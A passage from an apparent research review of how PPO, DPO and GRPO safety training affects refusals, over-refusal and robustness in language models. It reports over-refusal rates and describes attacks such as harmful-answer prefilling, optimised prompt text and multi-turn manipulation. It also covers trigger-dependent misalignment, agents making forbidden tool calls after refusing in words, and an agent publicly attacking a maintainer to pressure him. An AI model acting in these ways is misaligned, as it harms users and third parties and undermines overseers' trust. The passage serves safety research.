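Reinforcement learning allows a more direct remedy. Developers can write rules for how the model should respond to each kind of request and have a judge model check every sampled answer against them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) sorts requests into three groups. Dangerous requests call for a short, apologetic "hard refusal", questions about suicide or self-harm call for an empathetic "soft refusal", and harmless requests call for a full answer.

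The rules are short statements that the judge can mark true or false, such as "contains judgmental language" or "refers to a safety policy". Insulting or threatening language is unacceptable in both kinds of refusal, and references to a safety policy are undesirable in any response. The marks become a score that PPO adds to the ordinary helpfulness reward. A refusal that lectures the dog owner's neighbour on cruelty lowers the score, and any refusal to help the user with the frozen process lowers it further.

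Rule-based training reached an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety labels. The score reflects how well a model avoids both unsafe answers and over-refusal. Developers can also change a rule without collecting new labels. The main weakness is that requests can be misclassified. If the word "kill" causes a question about killing a computer process to be classed as dangerous, the rules reward the model for refusing a harmless request.

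Detailed grading rules can also keep training stable. *RUBAS* (2026) trained tool-using models with GRPO and graded them against a written rubric. A simpler rule that checked only whether the model had refused or used a tool couldn't tell a reasoned refusal from an empty reply. On one of the three models, GLM-4.7-Flash, both versions with coarse rewards degenerated, while the rubric still gave a useful signal. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trained similar models with a judge that scored the whole sequence of actions, because correct labels for each step rarely exist.

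The simplest approach is a single rule against over-refusal. *InvThink* (2025) tests a GRPO reward that subtracts 0.3 whenever the model refuses a prompt that the safety judge labels harmless. If the judge labels prompts by their wording alone, this penalty won't protect harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Over-refusal when reasoning models train with GRPO

GRPO doesn't avoid over-refusal just by training on the model's own answers. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* measured it in four models that reason before they answer. It also tested Beacon, a modified method with separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. Each cell gives the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, followed by over-refusal on XSTest:

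| Model | Before training | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% / 0.8% | 32.6% / 0.8% | 3.2% / 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% / 0.4% | 27.7% / 2.0% | 4.0% / 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% / 1.2% | 31.9% / 6.4% | 30.9% / 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% / 0.4% | 18.8% / 25.6% | 20.9% / 0.4% |

With plain GRPO, the model that became safest on HarmBench also refused the most harmless prompts. The two Qwen models rarely over-refused but barely became safer. One reason is that about half of the groups of eight answers in a preliminary study were entirely unsafe, so GRPO had no safe answers in those groups to compare with the unsafe ones.

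Beacon adds an example of a safe answer for the model to imitate on harmful prompts, so the model can learn even when every answer it samples is unsafe. It also applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, so the model is free to change its behaviour on harmful ones. Over-refusal stayed at or below 1.2% in all four models, but Beacon improved little on plain GRPO's HarmBench results for the two DeepSeek models.

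On XSTest, plain GRPO's over-refusal rate ranged from 0.8% to 25.6%, and DPO's from 13.6% to 37.4% across Cherednichenko and Klypa's eight models. GRPO's rates are lower, but it started from models that had already been trained extensively, while DPO started from base models with one round of SFT. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, DPO's rate was 4%, which is lower than GRPO's on two of the four reasoning models. The rate varied far more within each method, depending on the model, the prompts and the reward or labels, than it did between the two methods.

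## Whether safe behaviour lasts outside training

Persistence is the extent to which behaviour learned in training continues under conditions that training didn't include. A policy that refuses the dog request every time may still name a poison when the circumstances change, even if its training run was stable and avoided over-refusal. Researchers test persistence with unfamiliar prompts, such as disguised requests, and in new settings, such as long tasks in which the model can query databases or send emails. They also train the model further on something harmless, such as mathematics, and check whether it still refuses. PPO's reward and DPO's loss cover only the prompts and answers used in training, so a model from a run that looks healthy can still fail all these tests.

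### Unfamiliar requests

Janiak and colleagues found that PPO and DPO stayed much safer than SFT alone on unfamiliar harmful requests. They also tested ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model, and found that its safety dropped sharply on such requests. Human annotators agreed with the judge model on 98.4% of the safety ratings they checked, so errors by the judge probably don't explain these differences.

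These requests were new to the models, but they were still ordinary questions, and each model wrote its answer from the beginning. Safety training is much less reliable once a harmful answer has begun.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see what training had changed beyond the opening, they collected harmful answers to the same instructions and compared the safety-trained model with its base model at each position k:

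$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The divergence between a safety-trained model and its base model measures how differently the two would continue the same harmful text. For both Llama and Gemma models, it was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

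Starting a base model's answer with a refusal is also enough to make the model look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to give the refused help, and models learn this pattern before any safety training. Safety training can therefore reach a high safety rate by making such openings likely and changing little else.

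DPO's loss allows this because it adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer. Suppose the harmful answer to the dog request has 100 tokens, and training lowers the probability of the first one from 0.8 to 0.001. The answer's log-probability falls by 6.7. Lowering every token's log-probability by 0.067 would give the same total and loss, but only this second change would make the model less likely to continue a harmful answer that had already started.

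PPO's sampling doesn't solve the problem. Qi and colleagues explain that a policy that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever samples a harmful opening, so the reward model has little chance to penalise what would follow. The policy that maximises the objective PPO and DPO share could behave quite differently. Suppose the reference model, after a harmful opening, breaks off and refuses once in 1,000 answers, and the reward model scores such a recovery 2 points above carrying on. With a beta of 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of a recovery by e^40, so it would almost always break off. But if the policy being trained writes a harmful opening once in 10,000 answers, it writes a recovery about once in ten million, and PPO would probably never sample one to reward.

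### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to show the model recoveries directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse straight away, and otherwise it learned to refuse after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They added ordinary instructions, with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its helpfulness. The table gives attack success rates on the 330 instructions:

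| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Specially optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The gains were largest against attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer, which closely resemble the training examples. Attacks with optimised text still worked, but half as often as before. Recovery training did little harm to ordinary answers, with the model's win rate on a general chat test falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

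DPO usually produces shallow changes, but its loss function doesn't require this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged version of DPO on three models and measured how much training suppressed each token of 200 rejected answers. Total suppression was about three times as large as with standard DPO. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged models also resisted better when the opening of an answer was supplied for them.

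*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes a different approach that leaves the weights unchanged. Partway through an answer, it inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal state at that point. This state distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer went on, and much more clearly than the answer's own tokens did. A developer could run this check regularly during generation, but anyone running a downloaded model on their own software could leave it out.

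### A separate objective for refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) that DPO's loss itself is poorly suited to teaching refusals. DPO gives little weight to pairs with a wide margin. Once the harmful answer has become much less likely, DPO can therefore almost stop reinforcing the refusal, even if the refusal is still unlikely. With their beta of 0.5, a gap of 10 between the log-ratios leaves a weight of 0.7%.

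Their method, DOOR, trains on the two answers separately:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_{l,\le k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is a refusal, y_l a harmful answer and y_{l,≤k} its first k tokens. The first term is SFT on recoveries, and its weight doesn't shrink as the gap grows. The second term lowers the harmful answer's probability, with less force as the answer becomes less likely. A variant, W-DOOR, puts extra weight on the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing the reference model with a safety-trained one, which can be a DPO model.

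Attack success rates for Llama-3-8B were:

| Training | Harmful opening supplied | Optimised text in the prompt | Conversation over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| SFT with recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |

The DPO model was clearly the weakest of the four trained models against supplied openings. DPO mainly changed the first few tokens, and it made a refusal after a harmful opening less likely than in the original model, which fits the earlier evidence on likelihood displacement. The DPO model did about as well as the SFT model against optimised text, however. Adding recovery examples to DPO's training data made the model more robust, so DPO's loss function is only part of the problem.

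None of the methods helped much when an attacker led the model towards a harmful request over several turns. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the training data lacked such conversations. With the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, these attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time against DPO, 52.5% against DOOR and 34.7% against W-DOOR. There is therefore strong evidence that separating the two objectives helps when an answer has already begun badly, but only weak evidence that it helps in long conversations.

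### What DPO leaves inside the model

If safety training is shallow, a model may keep its harmful abilities and just stop using them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for signs of this inside GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They used DPO to train it on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, which lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to draw out extreme language.

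The feed-forward layers of a language model contain thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern in the model's internal state and, when active, adds a fixed vector to that state. Some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the internal state, then selected the 128 vectors most closely aligned with the direction the classifier used to detect toxicity.

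DPO left the toxic vectors almost unchanged. It taught the model to bypass them through small changes spread over many layers, which shifted the internal state away from the patterns that activate them. When the researchers made seven of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458, and the text stayed as fluent as before.

Later work disputes part of this account. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, studied the same model and three larger ones. They set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity and left the rest of the network as it was before training, which reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts reduced toxicity and the others increased it, for a net reduction.

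Yang and colleagues then changed four groups of neurons that together covered all the shifts that reduced toxicity. This lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, but slightly less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their results change the explanation of how DPO works, but they also found that the vectors themselves hardly changed. Lee and colleagues suspect that the pull towards the reference model keeps the changes small. PPO has a similar pull, and neither study trained a PPO model for comparison, so bypassing may not be specific to DPO. Both studies measured toxic language, which may work differently from refusals.

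### Further training on harmless data

If safety depends on small changes to the opening tokens, later training could undo it by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models on ordinary tasks and measured how many of the 330 harmful instructions they then followed. Before this training the rates were 1.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.8% for Gemma-1.1-7B. The table compares standard fine-tuning with a version that protects the opening:

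| Fine-tuning task | Llama, standard | Llama, protected | Gemma, standard | Gemma, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The protected version reduces a token's weight in training as its probability rises above its level in the safety-trained model, most strongly for tokens 2 to 5. If a token's probability doubles, its weight falls from 1 to 0.4 if it is one of those four, but only to about 0.97 if it comes later. This light constraint preserved most of Llama's refusals, which is further evidence that they depend on the opening of the response. Task performance was usually only slightly lower, but Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% with the protection and 41.7% without it.

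In these results, the effect depended heavily on the model and task, and mathematics looked nearly harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same mathematics dataset with ordinary adapters made them substantially less safe, although fine-tuning on harmful data did more damage. The paper's method, which protects the internal structure that refusals rely on instead of the opening tokens, preserved much more of the models' safety and kept mathematics scores competitive.

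A fall in refusals after fine-tuning can overstate the harm done, because an answer can be safe without containing a refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored about 91,000 answers to harmful prompts both for explicit refusals and for safety. The two scores disagreed on roughly 11% of the answers, and in 92% of these disagreements the safety judge rated the answer safe even though it contained no recognisable refusal.

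The method of later training may matter as much as its subject. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared models before and after further training, across several base models and sizes. SFT made them significantly more harmful, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made almost no difference. This is probably because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate text from other sources.

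That protection isn't guaranteed, since *Similar Models Learn Differently* found that some models lost refusals during GRPO on number puzzles. The comparison also concerns what happens after safety training, so it suggests preferring on-policy training in later stages to keep existing refusals, but it doesn't show that refusals taught with PPO last longer than those taught with DPO.

### Good behaviour that depends on context

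Further safety training can leave bad behaviour in place while hiding it from the usual tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to write insecure code without warning the user. Such training can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so that it starts to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful, harmless chat. On ordinary questions, less than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, the rate was 22.3%. A developer who tested the model only in ordinary chat would have missed nearly all the misbehaviour.

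Chat training worked better when it came after the training on insecure code. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 chat examples, 0.41% of its answers with the coding prompt were misaligned, still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic had already found this kind of context-dependent misbehaviour in 2025, in a model that had been through RLHF. In the same study, the Anthropic researchers substantially reduced misalignment during reinforcement learning by using inoculation prompting. The training prompt presents the unwanted behaviour as acceptable, for example by stating that the model may exploit the reward on coding tasks. The behaviour then no longer implies that the model is acting against its instructions, so it is less likely to spread.

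Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt can become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the prompt appeared again after training, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. All these experiments used SFT, so they only approximate what PPO or GRPO would do.

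### Refusing in words but not in actions

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse in text. An agent can also act by writing a tool call, a structured request that software carries out. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested in *Behavior Beyond Text* whether refusals carry over to tool calls. They gave five open models harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, first in plain chat and then with tools available. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected patient data.

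| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe tool call | The same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

For Qwen3-14B, refusing a request in chat barely predicted whether the model would act safely with tools. It made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and on 54% of all the harmful requests. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool version of each request was also worded differently from the chat version, because it named specific tools, so access to tools doesn't account for the whole gap between the two settings.

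Gupta and colleagues traced part of the failure to an internal signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool rather than by making its calls safer.

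A model can refuse a request in its answer and still attempt a forbidden tool call in the same interaction. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that were at the frontier in February 2026. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79% of the interactions where its final answer was a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7%, although much of its advantage came from using tools less often. Under a neutral prompt, the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of interactions with at least one tool call.

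Instructions helped, but not reliably. Reminding GPT-5.2 to check that each action was authorised raised the share of its interactions without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. Using software to block forbidden calls limits the damage even where training has failed. It reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, although they attempted such calls about as often as before.

More training on text refusals is an uncertain remedy. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on text refusals without tool calls, then tested them on 296 kinds of harmful behaviour absent from the training data. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the refusals carried over to tool calls without affecting the harmless behaviour tested. Other combinations gave inconclusive results, and each result came from a single random seed.

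### Agents in use

Such failures also occur outside experiments. Anthropic (2026) describes how an autonomous agent published an article attacking a volunteer for matplotlib, a plotting library, after he rejected its code contribution. The agent was trying to pressure him into reversing the decision. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran simulations to look for comparable behaviour in frontier models from six developers, including its own. Because the researchers were searching for failures, the simulations show what agents can do under some conditions, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

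None of this evidence about commercial agents shows whether PPO, DPO or another optimiser is to blame. Cherednichenko and Klypa point out that developers of proprietary models keep most of their safety training methods secret. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could come from the optimiser, the training data, the share of that data that involved tools, or how readily each model uses tools. Separating these causes would require training two models from the same weights on the same preferences, one with PPO and one with DPO, and then testing both with tools. Janiak and colleagues trained such a pair but tested it only on text.
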